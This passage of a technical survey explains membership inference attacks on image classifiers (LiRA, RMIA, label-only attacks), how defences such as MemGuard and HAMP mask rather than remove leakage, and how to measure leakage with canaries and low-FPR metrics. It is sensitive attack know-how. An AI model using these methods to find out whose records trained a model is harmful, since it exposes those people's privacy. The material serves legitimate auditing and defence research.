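The version above is the *online* attack. It needs shadow models trained on the target record, so an outsider must train new models for each new record. The *offline* attack trains only OUT models, in advance, and measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. For record A, an OUT model would score 5.5 or more only about 0.6% of the time, so the offline attack flags it too. This method is unreliable when the IN scores are far above the target's score. If record A's IN mean were 8 instead of 6, a score of 5.5 would be equally likely under both hypotheses, but the offline attack would still flag the record with the same confidence.

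Researchers disagree about how much weaker the offline attack is than the online one. Carlini and colleagues found that, at an FPR of 0.1%, the offline attack's TPR was at most 20% lower with the same number of shadow models. Others have measured a much larger gap. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) ran the published LiRA code on CIFAR-10 and got an AUC of 0.55 offline and 0.72 online. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports TPRs of 3.3% offline and 10.3% online at an FPR of 0.1%. Resisting offline LiRA alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

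Developers who evaluate their own defences rarely need the offline version. They can train each shadow model on a random half of the dataset, so that every record is IN for about half of the models and OUT for the rest, and the same models can be used for every record. Each model can also serve as the target once, with the others as its shadow models. The total training time is the number of models multiplied by the time to train one with the defence in place. Carlini and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so 256 of them would take about 26 hours on one machine. The attack improved little beyond 64 models.

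### Querying altered copies

If the developer trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each image, training also lowered the loss on those copies. LiRA can exploit this by querying the target with several copies and fitting Gaussians to their scores jointly. On CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR was 5.6% with the original image alone, 7.5% with its mirror image added, and 8.4% with 18 copies. Querying all 162 copies that training could have produced gave no further gain.

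This step depends on guessing the augmentation correctly, and a wrong guess here hurt the attack more than a wrong guess about any other training setting. Guessing the wrong optimiser made little difference. For a widely used pre-trained network, using shadow models with a similar architecture instead of the same one lowered the TPR from about 5% to 4%. Training the shadow models on data that didn't overlap with the target's made no difference, as long as the data came from the same population.

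### When shadow models are scarce

With eight shadow models, LiRA has to estimate each variance from about four scores, so the estimates are unreliable. When there are fewer than 64 models, the published code avoids this by using one variance for all records, but it still estimates the means separately for each record.

RMIA, the attack that Zarifzadeh and colleagues proposed, estimates no variances at all. It compares the target record $x$ with many other records $z$ from the population. For each pair it computes

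$$\text{LR}(x,z) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{\bar p(x)} \Big/ \frac{p_\theta(z)}{\bar p(z)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the target model's confidence in the correct class and $\bar p$ is the average confidence of the shadow models. The membership score is the share of the records $z$ for which this ratio is at least $\gamma$, a constant of 1 or more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target model has a confidence of 0.98 on $x$ and the shadow models average 0.70. The confidence is 1.4 times the usual level. If only 5 of 1,000 population records show a larger rise, $x$ gets a score of 0.995 with $\gamma = 1$. In the offline version, the attacker has only OUT models and scales up their average to make up for the missing IN models.

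Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%.

| Shadow models | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online | RMIA, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532, 0.48% | not possible | 0.686, 1.19% |
| 2 | 0.544, 0.67% | 0.640, 0.76% | 0.701, 1.71% |
| 4 | 0.546, 0.97% | 0.670, 1.38% | 0.710, 2.91% |
| 127 offline, 254 online | 0.552, 1.37% | 0.720, 3.39% | 0.717, 4.18% |

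RMIA is clearly better than LiRA when the attacker can train only a few shadow models. The evidence conflicts for larger numbers. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA beats LiRA however many shadow models the attacker trains, but *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* reports that it doesn't with more than 128.

Brännvall's explanation is that both attacks compute a likelihood ratio, but LiRA estimates four numbers for each record and RMIA, with $\gamma$ set to 1, only one. Simpler attacks do better when there is little data to estimate from, and more complex ones overtake them as the data grows. In Brännvall's comparison on 12 combinations of dataset and network, the simpler attacks tended to do better at low FPR with 8 shadow models and the more complex ones with 254, with the order reversing at around 32 to 64.

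BaVarIA, Brännvall's own attack, modifies LiRA for intermediate numbers of shadow models. It starts from a variance based on all records and moves towards the record's own as more scores become available, whereas LiRA switches abruptly from a shared variance to individual ones. With very many models it becomes the same as online LiRA. With 64 shadow models and an FPR of 1%, it beat LiRA in all 12 cases online, but raised the average TPR only from 26.6% to 27.2%. Offline, where it also replaces the missing IN scores with an estimate from the pooled data, it beat LiRA in 10 of the 12 cases and raised the average from 21.6% to 24.6%. These figures are for BaVarIA-n, which keeps LiRA's Gaussians. A second variant, which uses heavier-tailed distributions, has a slightly better AUC but does worse at low FPR when there are few shadow models.

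A developer's own audit can be even smaller. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's open-source auditing toolkit, which includes both LiRA and RMIA. In its CIFAR-10 example, online LiRA with seven shadow models had an AUC of 0.607, offline LiRA 0.530, and RMIA with three shadow models 0.567. An audit of this size can reveal a badly leaking model, but it is little use for comparing good defences.

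### The best attack can change with the defence

A defence can change which attack is strongest. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* compares LiRA with individual variances and LiRA with a shared variance on CIFAR-10, using 256 shadow models for each. On the less regularised model, individual variances gave the higher TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, with 10.3% against 9.1%. After stronger regularisation, the shared variance did better, with 3.5% against 2.7%. An evaluator who ran only the version with individual variances would see the TPR fall by a factor of 3.8, but comparing the best attack on each model gives a factor of 2.9. On CIFAR-100, individual variances stayed ahead after regularisation, so it is safer to run both versions.

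RMIA can also outperform LiRA when a defence leaves very little to detect. Brännvall tested models trained using DP-SGD with heavy noise. RMIA had the highest TPR in all four test cases, but it reached only 1.2% to 1.5% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

An attacker also needs a threshold, and an outsider can't set it using the target's own members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* therefore sets it from the shadow models alone, as the median of their individual thresholds. This worked less well on strongly regularised models. On CIFAR-10, online LiRA's FPR averaged 0.033% when the intended rate was 0.001%. Evaluations that choose the threshold on the target model measure how well the scores separate members from non-members. This is useful for comparing defences but overstates what a real attacker could achieve.

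### Confidence masking

All of these attacks use the model's confidence. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *confidence masking* for defences that hide or distort the confidence scores while barely changing the predicted labels. MemGuard, for example, changes none of the predicted labels.

Such a defence can't stop an attack that uses only labels. The simplest is the gap attack, which predicts that every correctly classified record is a member, so its advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy.

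The gap attack gives a quick test for masking. Any attacker who sees the confidence scores also sees the labels, so an attack on the scores should do at least as well as the gap attack. If a defence makes the score attack do much worse than the gap attack, it has hidden the signal without removing it. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested MemGuard on Purchase-100, it lowered the accuracy of the confidence attack from 86.1% to 50.0%, equivalent to guessing, while the gap attack stayed at 67.1%.

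MemGuard's original evaluation missed this because its attackers tuned their classifiers on shadow models without MemGuard. Those classifiers relied on high confidence, the signal that MemGuard distorts.

### Label-only attacks

To do better than the gap attack, an attacker needs more than one bit of information from each record. Choquette-Choo and colleagues alter the record and observe when the predicted label changes. The predicted label of a training record tends to withstand larger changes than that of other records, so a stable label suggests membership.

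The idea is exact for logistic regression, the simplest kind of classifier. For a record $x$ and a model with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance to the boundary between the two classes is

$$\frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert} = \frac{\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The numerator is the score that LiRA uses. An attacker who can measure the distance therefore knows as much as one who sees the confidence. For deep networks this is only an approximation, but it works well in practice. Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured the stability of the label in three ways:

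- The augmentation attack queries a few rotated or shifted copies, and a classifier that the attacker trained on a shadow model decides from the pattern of right and wrong labels. It needs very few queries but was usually the weakest of the three, except on models that had trained on such copies.
- The noise attack adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label stays correct. It did best with fewer than 300 queries, and it also works on tables of data, where rotating a record makes no sense.
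- The boundary attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. It was the most precise with a large budget, and matched the best attack on confidence scores after about 2,500 queries.

2,500 queries cost about 25 cents at one commercial service's prices. A limit on queries per account would be a weak defence, since an attacker can open several accounts. Even with fewer than 100 queries, the label-only attacks beat the gap attack by four percentage points.

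On Purchase-100, the noise attack was right 87.4% of the time both with and without MemGuard. Adversarial regularisation, which trains the model together with a membership classifier and penalises the model whenever that classifier succeeds, was a somewhat better defence. It brought the confidence attack within three points of chance, but label-only attacks were still much more accurate because the gap between training and test accuracy had hardly narrowed. It did limit their advantage over the gap attack to at most about three points.

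Choquette-Choo and colleagues then tried other defences on CIFAR-10 models trained on just 2,500 images. Only strong L2 regularisation (heavy weight decay) and differentially private training consistently reduced leakage, including on outliers, and both made the models clearly less accurate. Pretraining on other data helped, and combining it with differential privacy gave the best balance between accuracy and resistance to attack.

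These experiments used small, heavily overfitted models and measured average accuracy, so they don't show that label-only attacks can identify members confidently. *OSLO* (2024) says that existing label-only attacks usually need many queries and struggle to reach a high TPR at low FPR. Evaluators have to test whether a label-only attack can do this against a particular defence.

### HAMP, a worked case

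HAMP, a defence from Zitao Chen and Karthik Pattabiraman, has two parts. During training, it softens the labels and rewards less certain predictions to make the model less overconfident on its members. When someone queries the finished model, HAMP replaces the confidence scores with random ones that preserve the ranking of the classes but are otherwise meaningless.

Aerni and colleagues tested HAMP on CIFAR-10 at 88% test accuracy. Standard LiRA had a TPR of only 2.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. When they turned off the masking step, which randomises the scores, and attacked the same models, leakage was about ten times as high. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from masking.

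They then built a simple label-only attack:

1. Make 18 copies of the target record, using fixed shifts and mirror images.
2. Query every shadow model with the copies, and write down a 1 for each copy it classifies correctly and a 0 for each one it gets wrong.
3. For each target record, train a logistic regression on these lists of 18 digits to tell IN models from OUT models.
4. Query the target model with the same copies and use the regression's estimated probability as the membership score.

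This nearly tripled the TPR of standard LiRA at the same FPR, without searching for the class boundary and with only 18 queries to the target per record. The attack still follows LiRA in running a separate test for each record, but it uses a signal that HAMP does not change.

The result is worse for canaries, which represent the most vulnerable records. The label-only attack had a TPR of 28.5% on them, more than ten points above standard LiRA. LiRA on the unmasked scores was still more than twice as strong as the label-only attack, so 28.5% probably understates the leakage from HAMP's models by a wide margin. Aerni and colleagues expect that more computationally intensive label-only attacks could close the gap. An attacker could also use the order of the other classes, which HAMP preserves and the label-only attack does not use. An attacker with white-box access can skip the masking step.

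### How to adapt an attack

LiRA assumes that the model's confidence in the correct class is the strongest evidence of membership, so the evaluator should look for any step in the defence that changes this confidence without changing what the model learned. If such a step runs only when someone queries the model, the evaluator can switch it off and run LiRA again. If the attack then becomes much more successful, as with HAMP, the step was masking membership. A defence without such a step can still mask confidence through training, as adversarial regularisation does, and a comparison with the gap attack can reveal this.

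An attack should use whatever evidence of membership the defence leaves exposed. A useful classifier must return a label, so an attacker can always get the labels of altered copies of a record. In the self-supervised models that Aerni and colleagues studied, the strongest evidence was in the encoder's loss. With distillation, a record can affect the student through the teacher's predictions on other, similar records, so an attack may have to query those as well.

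Every shadow model should go through the whole defence, with the same training steps and settings as the target and the same masking step when the attacker queries it. Otherwise the attacker learns what members look like in an undefended model, which was the mistake in MemGuard's evaluation. If the defence has several training stages, each shadow model has to repeat all of them, so evaluating a slow defence takes a lot of compute.

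The evaluator then has to choose a statistical test that suits the new signal. LiRA's Gaussians work for a continuous score but not for a list of right and wrong answers, so the attack on HAMP uses logistic regression. Sometimes a simple conversion lets the evaluator keep the Gaussians. The encoder attack uses a similarity $\rho$ between −1 and 1, and Aerni and colleagues converted it to $\log\big((1+\rho)/(1-\rho)\big)$, which is roughly Gaussian.

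The evaluator should run the standard attacks alongside the adapted one and report the strongest result for each defence. Even for ordinary LiRA, Aerni and colleagues tried two ways of computing the score, with one query and with 18, and reported whichever found the most members. Failing to find a better attack doesn't mean none exists. Aerni and colleagues tried and failed to improve on LiRA for a distillation defence that trains its student on synthetic images, but they still think the images could give a future attacker something to exploit.

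## Measuring how much a model leaks

An attack gives every record a score, and anyone comparing defences has to reduce thousands of those scores to one or two metrics. Each of the usual metrics leaves out some information, and which of two defences ranks higher can depend on the metric.

### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of an attack's guesses that are correct, normally on an even mix of members and non-members. It counts missing a member and wrongly flagging a non-member as equally bad. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Both measure average performance, so they can be low even when the attack is reliably right about a few people.

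Suppose, hypothetically, that attack A identifies 10% of the members with certainty and gives no information about anyone else. Attack B gives a little information about everyone. Its scores for members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, but the members' mean is 0.36 standard deviations higher.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.60 |
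| Best accuracy | 55% | 57% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 10.1% | 0.3% |

Attack B has higher accuracy and AUC, but only attack A can identify any training-set members with confidence. AUC barely reflects this difference because FPRs below 0.1% cover a thousandth of the ROC curve's width and so contribute at most 0.001 to the area.

Real attacks with similar AUCs can also differ widely at low false positive rates (FPRs). In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, the global threshold attack had a higher AUC than offline LiRA on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model (0.60 against 0.56). But at an FPR of 0.1%, it did no better than guessing, while offline LiRA found 3.3% of the members. Golbari and colleagues describe a rival attack whose AUC looked competitive with their own, but at an FPR of 0.01% the rival found 0.11% of the members and theirs found 2.76%. So a low AUC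 is weak evidence that a model doesn't leak, although a high AUC proves that it does.

### The true positive rate at a low false positive rate

For these reasons, most recent evaluations report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, usually 0.1%, but this measure doesn't suit every purpose. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) chooses the metric according to which mistake is worse. For a copyright owner searching for every stolen work in a training set, a missed member is worse than a false alarm, so the paper measures how many non-members an attack can rule out while missing almost no members. For medical or financial records, it uses the TPR at low FPR.

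The choice of metric affects which attack looks strongest. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate attack in Chen and colleagues' tests used a simple score based on the model's confidence and was right 66% of the time, while LiRA was right less than 60% of the time. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, LiRA found 1.38% of the members and the simpler attack found 0.41%. An evaluator who picked the attack by accuracy would therefore have tested the defences against the one that was weaker at this low FPR.

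### One exposed record in a large dataset

Aerni and colleagues object that the TPR at low FPR is still an average, because it gives the share of all members that an attacker finds. People in a training set care about their own records, and someone whose record an attacker can identify with certainty is not helped by the other 99.9% being safe.

They illustrate this with a deliberately useless defence called "name and shame". The developer picks one record in advance and, instead of a model, publishes a single digit: 1 if that record was in the training set and 0 if it wasn't. This exposes the chosen record completely and reveals nothing about any other. Yet if an evaluator pools the whole dataset $D$, every attack satisfies

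$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

where $|D|$ is the number of records. On all records but one, the attacker can only guess, and guessing raises the TPR and the FPR equally. The chosen record is a member in half of the runs, and then it is one of $|D|/2$ members, so catching it adds $1/|D|$ to the TPR on average. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% can't exceed 0.102%, which looks like almost perfect privacy. Adding another 50,000 harmless records would halve the excess over guessing without helping the exposed person.

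Ordinary training produces a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues obtained 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the images, so that every image was a member for exactly 10,000 of them. They used 64 models as LiRA's shadow models, attacked the other 19,936, and summarised the same scores in two ways:

- At the population level, they set a threshold for each model that wrongly flagged 0.1% of its non-members, measured the share of members it caught, and averaged over the models. The TPR was 4%.
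- At the sample level, they set a threshold for each image, so that the attack wrongly flagged that image in at most 0.1% of the models that hadn't trained on it. They then measured how often it caught the image in the models that had. For the most exposed image, the TPR was 99.9%.

The highest of 50,000 estimates tends to be too high, but not by much here, because each estimate is based on about 10,000 models whose training data included the image. The most exposed images were mislabelled (a picture of people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or unusual (a boat on land). Exposure fell quickly down the ranking. For the 500 most exposed images pooled together, the TPR was 63%.

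### One threshold, many false positive rates

Pooling also hides differences in FPR between records. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that the pooled TPR and FPR are the averages of each record's own rates at the shared threshold. A pooled FPR of 0.1% could mean 0.1% for every record, or 10% for one record in a hundred and zero for the rest. They warn that pooling can distort conclusions about which defence is more private.

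Their remedy uses scores that LiRA already collects. For each record, the evaluator subtracts the mean of the OUT scores, divides by their standard deviation, and flips the sign if members tend to score lower than non-members. Every record's non-member scores then follow roughly the same bell curve, so one threshold gives all records the same FPR. In tests on census records and small images, plain pooling overestimated the average per-record TPR, which Jälkö and colleagues measured with 4,096 models. The corrected estimate came close to that average with only 64 models. It is still an average, and they say it is unsuitable for judging the worst case.

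They also found that the usual way of training shadow models biases the evaluation. If each model trains on a random half of one fixed pool, the training sets overlap, and the models vary less than they would if each had fresh data from the population. This makes LiRA's IN and OUT scores look better separated. For $N$ training records from a pool of $N_+$, the variance due to the choice of records is multiplied by $1 - N/N_+$, which is one half in the usual set-up. If all the variance came from that choice, a true AUC of 0.60 would be measured as 0.64.

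Some of the variance comes from the randomness of training, which overlapping data doesn't reduce, so dividing the whole variance by this factor can overcorrect, as it did on the census records. Whether the correction is appropriate also depends on the attacker, because someone who knows the pool faces the smaller variance, while an outsider who knows only the population faces the larger one.

### Canaries

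Few evaluators can measure leakage separately for every record. At an FPR of 0.1%, they need 1,000 models that didn't train on a record to expect even one false alarm on it, or about 2,000 models in all if half of them train on it. At six minutes per model, 20,000 models would take 83 days on one machine. Standard evaluations need fewer models because they attack the whole dataset, which gives a population average. Auditors of differentially private algorithms often attack one worst-case record, which takes thousands of models.

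Aerni and colleagues chose a design between these two. They insert a few hundred canaries, train a few dozen models, and count the attack's successes only on the canaries. This works only if the canaries are about as exposed as the most exposed real record. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, 500 random images would reproduce the population figure of about 4%, and even the 500 most exposed images understate the worst case. But 500 images with random wrong labels closely matched the ROC curve of the single most exposed image, using 64 models instead of 20,000. Mislabelled images are so exposed because a model is confident that a cat is a truck only if it has memorised that example.

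Canaries have to suit the defence because a defence may ignore whatever makes them stand out. A self-supervised encoder never sees labels, so a wrong label makes an image no easier to detect. For those models, Aerni and colleagues used ImageNet pictures, which differ from anything in CIFAR-10. For SELENA, a distillation defence, they used mislabelled images that had a near-copy elsewhere in the training set. For DP-SGD, they tried three kinds of outlier and reported the worst result. Using mislabelled images everywhere would have made some of these defences look much safer than they are. Choosing canaries still depends on judgement, and Aerni and colleagues regard finding a systematic method as an open problem.

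Training on some canaries also shouldn't make the others easier to classify. If an evaluator inserted hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each picture would become easier to classify without memorising it. Random wrong labels avoid this because they contain no pattern to learn. Aerni and colleagues took each ImageNet canary from a different class for the same reason. They also avoided adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, because training on many of these would help the model classify others correctly without having trained on them.

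Jälkö and colleagues point out that real records may be more or less exposed than the canaries. Aerni and colleagues chose mislabelled and odd images as canaries because real datasets contain such records, and because these were the most exposed images in CIFAR-10. They did not let an attacker design the whole dataset, since developers choose empirical defences on the grounds that such cases are unrealistic. A canary result therefore estimates the worst case in natural data, and most people in the training set face a lower risk.

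### Sixteen false alarms

The main experiments by Aerni and colleagues use 500 canaries and 64 models per defence. The other 49,500 training images are the same in every model, and each canary is in the training set of exactly 32 models. The attack targets each model in turn. Keeping most of the data fixed gives the attacker extra knowledge, but in a check this didn't inflate the measured leakage.

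The design produces 64 × 500 = 32,000 guesses. Half of them, 16,000, concern non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% means 16 false alarms. This is a small number to base a threshold on. If false alarms are independent, observing 16 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from 9 to 26. The same calculation for other designs gives the following ranges:

| Design | Guesses on non-members | False alarms at 0.1% FPR | Plausible range for the true FPR |
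|---|---|---|---|
| 500 canaries, 1 model | 250 | 0.25 | too few to measure |
| 500 canaries, 64 models | 16,000 | 16 | 0.06% to 0.16% |
| All of CIFAR-10, 1 model | 25,000 | 25 | 0.06% to 0.15% |
| 1 image, 19,936 models | 9,968 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |

The effect of an error in the FPR depends on the shape of the ROC curve near the threshold. Where the curve is flat, the error barely changes the TPR. For an attack close to guessing, TPR rises in step with FPR, so the measured TPR could be off by more than half.

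The TPR is also uncertain, because the 16,000 guesses on members involve only 500 different canaries. Suppose the TPR is 30%. If the guesses were independent, the 95% margin would be 0.7 percentage points either way. If the attack always caught some canaries and never caught the rest, the margin would be about 4 points. The real margin is somewhere between, so a two-point gap between defences may be noise, but a 20-point gap isn't. Aerni and colleagues reduce the noise in their comparisons by using the same random assignments for every defence, and the same canaries for defences that need the same type.

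Measuring leakage at lower false-positive rates (FPRs) takes more guesses, because at 0.01% this design allows only 1.6 false alarms. Halving the width of any of these ranges takes about four times as many models.

### Thresholds set by an outsider

Najeeb Jebreel and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that standard evaluations make attacks look more effective than they are. Evaluators normally set the threshold on the target model, assume that half of the candidates are members, and seldom check whether an attack flags the same records when the developer retrains the model. Jebreel and colleagues changed all three practices and also trained the models with stronger regularisation, which weakens LiRA by itself.

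With thresholds from shadow models, online LiRA often missed the intended FPR. On strongly regularised CIFAR-10 models, at an intended FPR of 0.1%, its actual FPR averaged 0.19%, with a standard deviation of 0.87 percentage points across 256 target models. An attacker with only one target model can't tell how far off the threshold is. The version of LiRA that uses one variance for all records averaged 0.10%, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 points, so part of the error comes from the choice of attack.

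Setting the threshold on the target is a bigger problem at an intended false positive rate of 0.001%. A CIFAR-10 model in these tests has about 25,000 non-members, so that rate allows only 0.25 false positives. The threshold must therefore allow none, so every flagged record is a member by construction. Jebreel and colleagues measured 100% precision with thresholds set on the target. With thresholds from shadow models, average precision for online LiRA fell to 91% when members made up 10% of the candidates, and to 67% when they made up 1%.

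Chen and colleagues call the two settings audit mode and attack mode, and their results also depend on the attack. For a CIFAR-100 model, with only five shadow models, LiRA's accuracy fell from 74.2% in audit mode to 67.5% in attack mode. RMIA's accuracy fell by one point, and an attack that predicts a separate threshold for each record from non-members' scores stayed at 80.5%. Comparisons of defences should use audit mode, because a defence shouldn't get credit when one attack has trouble choosing a threshold that another may choose better.

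### When members are rare

Precision is the share of flagged records that really are members. It depends on how common members are among the candidates. If members make up a share $\pi$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

On the strongly regularised CIFAR-10 model, online LiRA had a TPR of 2.7% at an FPR of 0.1%. Out of 100,000 candidates, it would flag the following numbers:

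| Share of members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,362 | 50 | 96% |
| 10% | 272 | 90 | 75% |
| 1% | 27 | 99 | 21% |

The model and the attack are the same in every row, but a flagged record is almost certainly a member in the first row and probably not a member in the last. When Jebreel and colleagues set the threshold from shadow models instead, precision averaged 95%, 73% and 22%. At this FPR, precision depends far more on how rare members are than on where the threshold comes from.

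Uncertainty in the FPR makes precision uncertain too. If an evaluator estimated an FPR of 0.1% but the true value were 0.06%, precision in the last row would be 31%. If the true value were 0.16%, precision would be 15%.

Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, raise the same concern about language models. Their training data is a tiny fraction of all possible text, so an attack with a high AUC could still produce mostly false alarms.

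How precise an attack must be to count as a threat is debatable. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, from the same research group as Jebreel, sets the threshold at 95% precision when members make up 10% of candidates. Below that, according to the review, people whose records an attack has flagged can plausibly deny that they were in the training set. By the formula, reaching 95% requires a TPR at least 171 times the FPR, which means a TPR of 17% at an FPR of 0.1%. If members make up 1% of candidates, no attack can reach 95% precision at that FPR, because it would need a TPR of 188%.

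A fixed precision threshold of 95% has two weaknesses. First, whether an attack meets it depends on the chosen FPR. Online LiRA on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model falls short at an FPR of 0.1%, with a precision of 92%, but easily exceeds the threshold at 0.001%. Second, an attack with precision well below 95% can still do harm. If it raises the probability that someone took part in an addiction study from 1% to 21%, that person has lost some privacy, even though a guess that they took part would probably be wrong. Jebreel and colleagues accept that moderate precision doesn't remove the risk, since an attacker may use the results to choose whom to investigate further.

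None of this changes the order of the defences. At a given FPR and share of members, a higher TPR always means higher precision.

### Whether the same records are flagged again

Jebreel and colleagues repeated the attack 12 times on strongly regularised CIFAR-10 models, changing only the random seeds. Each run trained 256 models, and a record counted as flagged if the attack identified it as a training record in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the 12 runs together flagged 4,833 records, but only 367 (7.6%) were flagged in every run. At 0.1%, they flagged 18,132 records, of which 2,748 (15.2%) were flagged in every run.

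These percentages exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a run can only shrink the set of records that every run flagged and enlarge the set that any run flagged. At an FPR of 0.001%, two runs shared on average 954 of the 2,142 records that either had flagged, so a record flagged in one run had about a 62% chance of being flagged in another. The list was still unstable when Jebreel and colleagues kept only records that the attack caught in at least 64 of the 128 models and never wrongly flagged. Under that rule, 401 records qualified in at least one run and none in all 12.

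Many records score near the threshold, and small changes in training push them to one side or the other. Ranking records by the gap between their typical IN and OUT scores gives steadier results. When Jebreel and colleagues set the length of the ranked list so that 368 records appeared on it in every run, the lists contained 2,280 different records in total, about half as many as with the threshold. About 90% of the records that dropped out of the top 1% in some run were still in the top 6%.

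For a developer, this means that one run can't identify a short list of vulnerable records to remove or protect. A released model may still be unsafe, because its weights are fixed and any records its training run exposed remain exposed.

### Two questions about the same model

The canary TPR estimates how likely an attacker is to find a record of the kind that training memorises most, which matters to anyone whose record might be unusual. The precision of an outsider's attack, measured at a realistic share of members, estimates how likely a flagged record is to have been in the training data. This matters to a person whose record has been flagged and to a regulator judging the typical risk.

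Both can be correct for the same model. If members make up 1% of candidates, an attack on the most exposed image in the 20,000-model study would have a precision of 91% at an FPR of 0.1%, while an attack with the population's TPR of 4% would have a precision of 29%. To reach the higher precision, an attacker would need a threshold that keeps the FPR at 0.1% for that one image, and Aerni and colleagues needed nearly 20,000 models to set theirs. An attacker with 256 shadow models would have to estimate the threshold from fitted curves, which are least reliable in the tails.

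Comparisons of defences should report the canary TPR first, because a defence can lower every population figure while leaving the most exposed records as easy to identify as before. The population TPR at the same FPR is also worth reporting, as is the number of false positives behind each figure. Precision is useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, but it needs a stated estimate of how many candidates are members.

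## Regularisation: what it removes and when it fails

Attacks such as LiRA succeed when a model's loss on a record depends heavily on whether that record was in the training set. Regularisation weakens this dependence. It can keep the loss on members from falling close to zero or lower the loss on non-members, and either change brings LiRA's IN and OUT curves closer together. It can also make training more random, which widens both curves so that they overlap more. These effects are strong for the average record, but there is less evidence for the most exposed records, and it is much less encouraging.

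### Overfitting and attack success

Yeom and colleagues proved a direct link between overfitting and the success of one simple attack. Suppose the loss on any record lies between 0 and some maximum $B$, and the attacker calls a record a member with probability $1 - \ell/B$. If the average loss is $L_{\text{train}}$ on members and $L_{\text{test}}$ on non-members, the attack's TPR is $1 - L_{\text{train}}/B$ and its FPR is $1 - L_{\text{test}}/B$. Subtracting one from the other gives

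$$\text{advantage} = \frac{L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{train}}}{B}$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then $B = 1$ and the attack, known as the gap attack, has an advantage equal to the gap between training and test accuracy.

The theorem proves that a model with a wide gap leaks, because anyone can run this attack. If the gap is narrow, the theorem proves only that this attack is weak, and a better attack can use information that the averages discard.

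The accuracy gap leaves out a lot of information because it ignores how confident the model is. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, a standard CIFAR-10 network classified 99.94% of its training images and 93.63% of the test images correctly, so the gap attack would have an advantage of only about 6 points. But the average loss was 71 times as high on the test images (0.2272, or about 80% confidence) as on the training images (0.0032, or about 99.7% confidence). Online LiRA found 10.3% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%.

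Jebreel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting this loss ratio alongside accuracy. Across 41 configurations, models with a higher ratio were more vulnerable to LiRA, and those with a ratio below 2 were much less so. However, a low ratio doesn't guarantee safety. A network trained on Purchase-100 had a ratio of only 1.70, yet LiRA found 4.5% of its members at an FPR of 0.1%, more than it found on a regularised CIFAR-10 network with a ratio of 1.88.

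### How each method weakens the signal

Weight decay adds the penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In logistic regression, smaller weights mean lower confidence at the same distance from the class boundary. In a deep network the relationship is looser, but fitting an unusual record still tends to require large weights, which the penalty discourages.

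Dropout keeps the network from relying on a particular combination of units to recognise a particular record. In image networks, neighbouring units carry much the same information, so switching off a few removes little of it. Spatial dropout therefore switches off whole feature maps (the grids of outputs that each filter produces).

Early stopping limits how many times the model sees each record. Networks usually learn common patterns first and fit the exceptions later, so stopping early prevents much of the memorisation but also some useful learning.

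Data augmentation changes each training image every time the network sees it, so fitting one exact version no longer helps. Cutout blanks out a patch of the image. CutMix replaces a patch with one from another training image and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area, so the network also learns to make less certain predictions.

Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class below 100% and spreads the rest over all the classes. With 100 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.5, the target is 50.5% for the correct class and 0.5% for each of the others. Pushing the model's confidence to 100% no longer reduces the training loss, but the model can still fit the smoothed targets more closely on its training records than on new ones.

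The other three methods aim at membership inference directly. Adversarial regularisation, from *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (2018), trains the classifier $f$ against an attacker $h$, a second network that sees the classifier's output and the correct label and estimates the probability of membership. The objective is

$$\min_f \Big( L(f) + \beta \max_h G(f,h) \Big)$$

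where $L(f)$ is the average classification loss on the training set $D$ and

$$G(f,h) = \frac{1}{2|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log h(f(x),y) + \frac{1}{2|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\log\big(1-h(f(x),y)\big)$$

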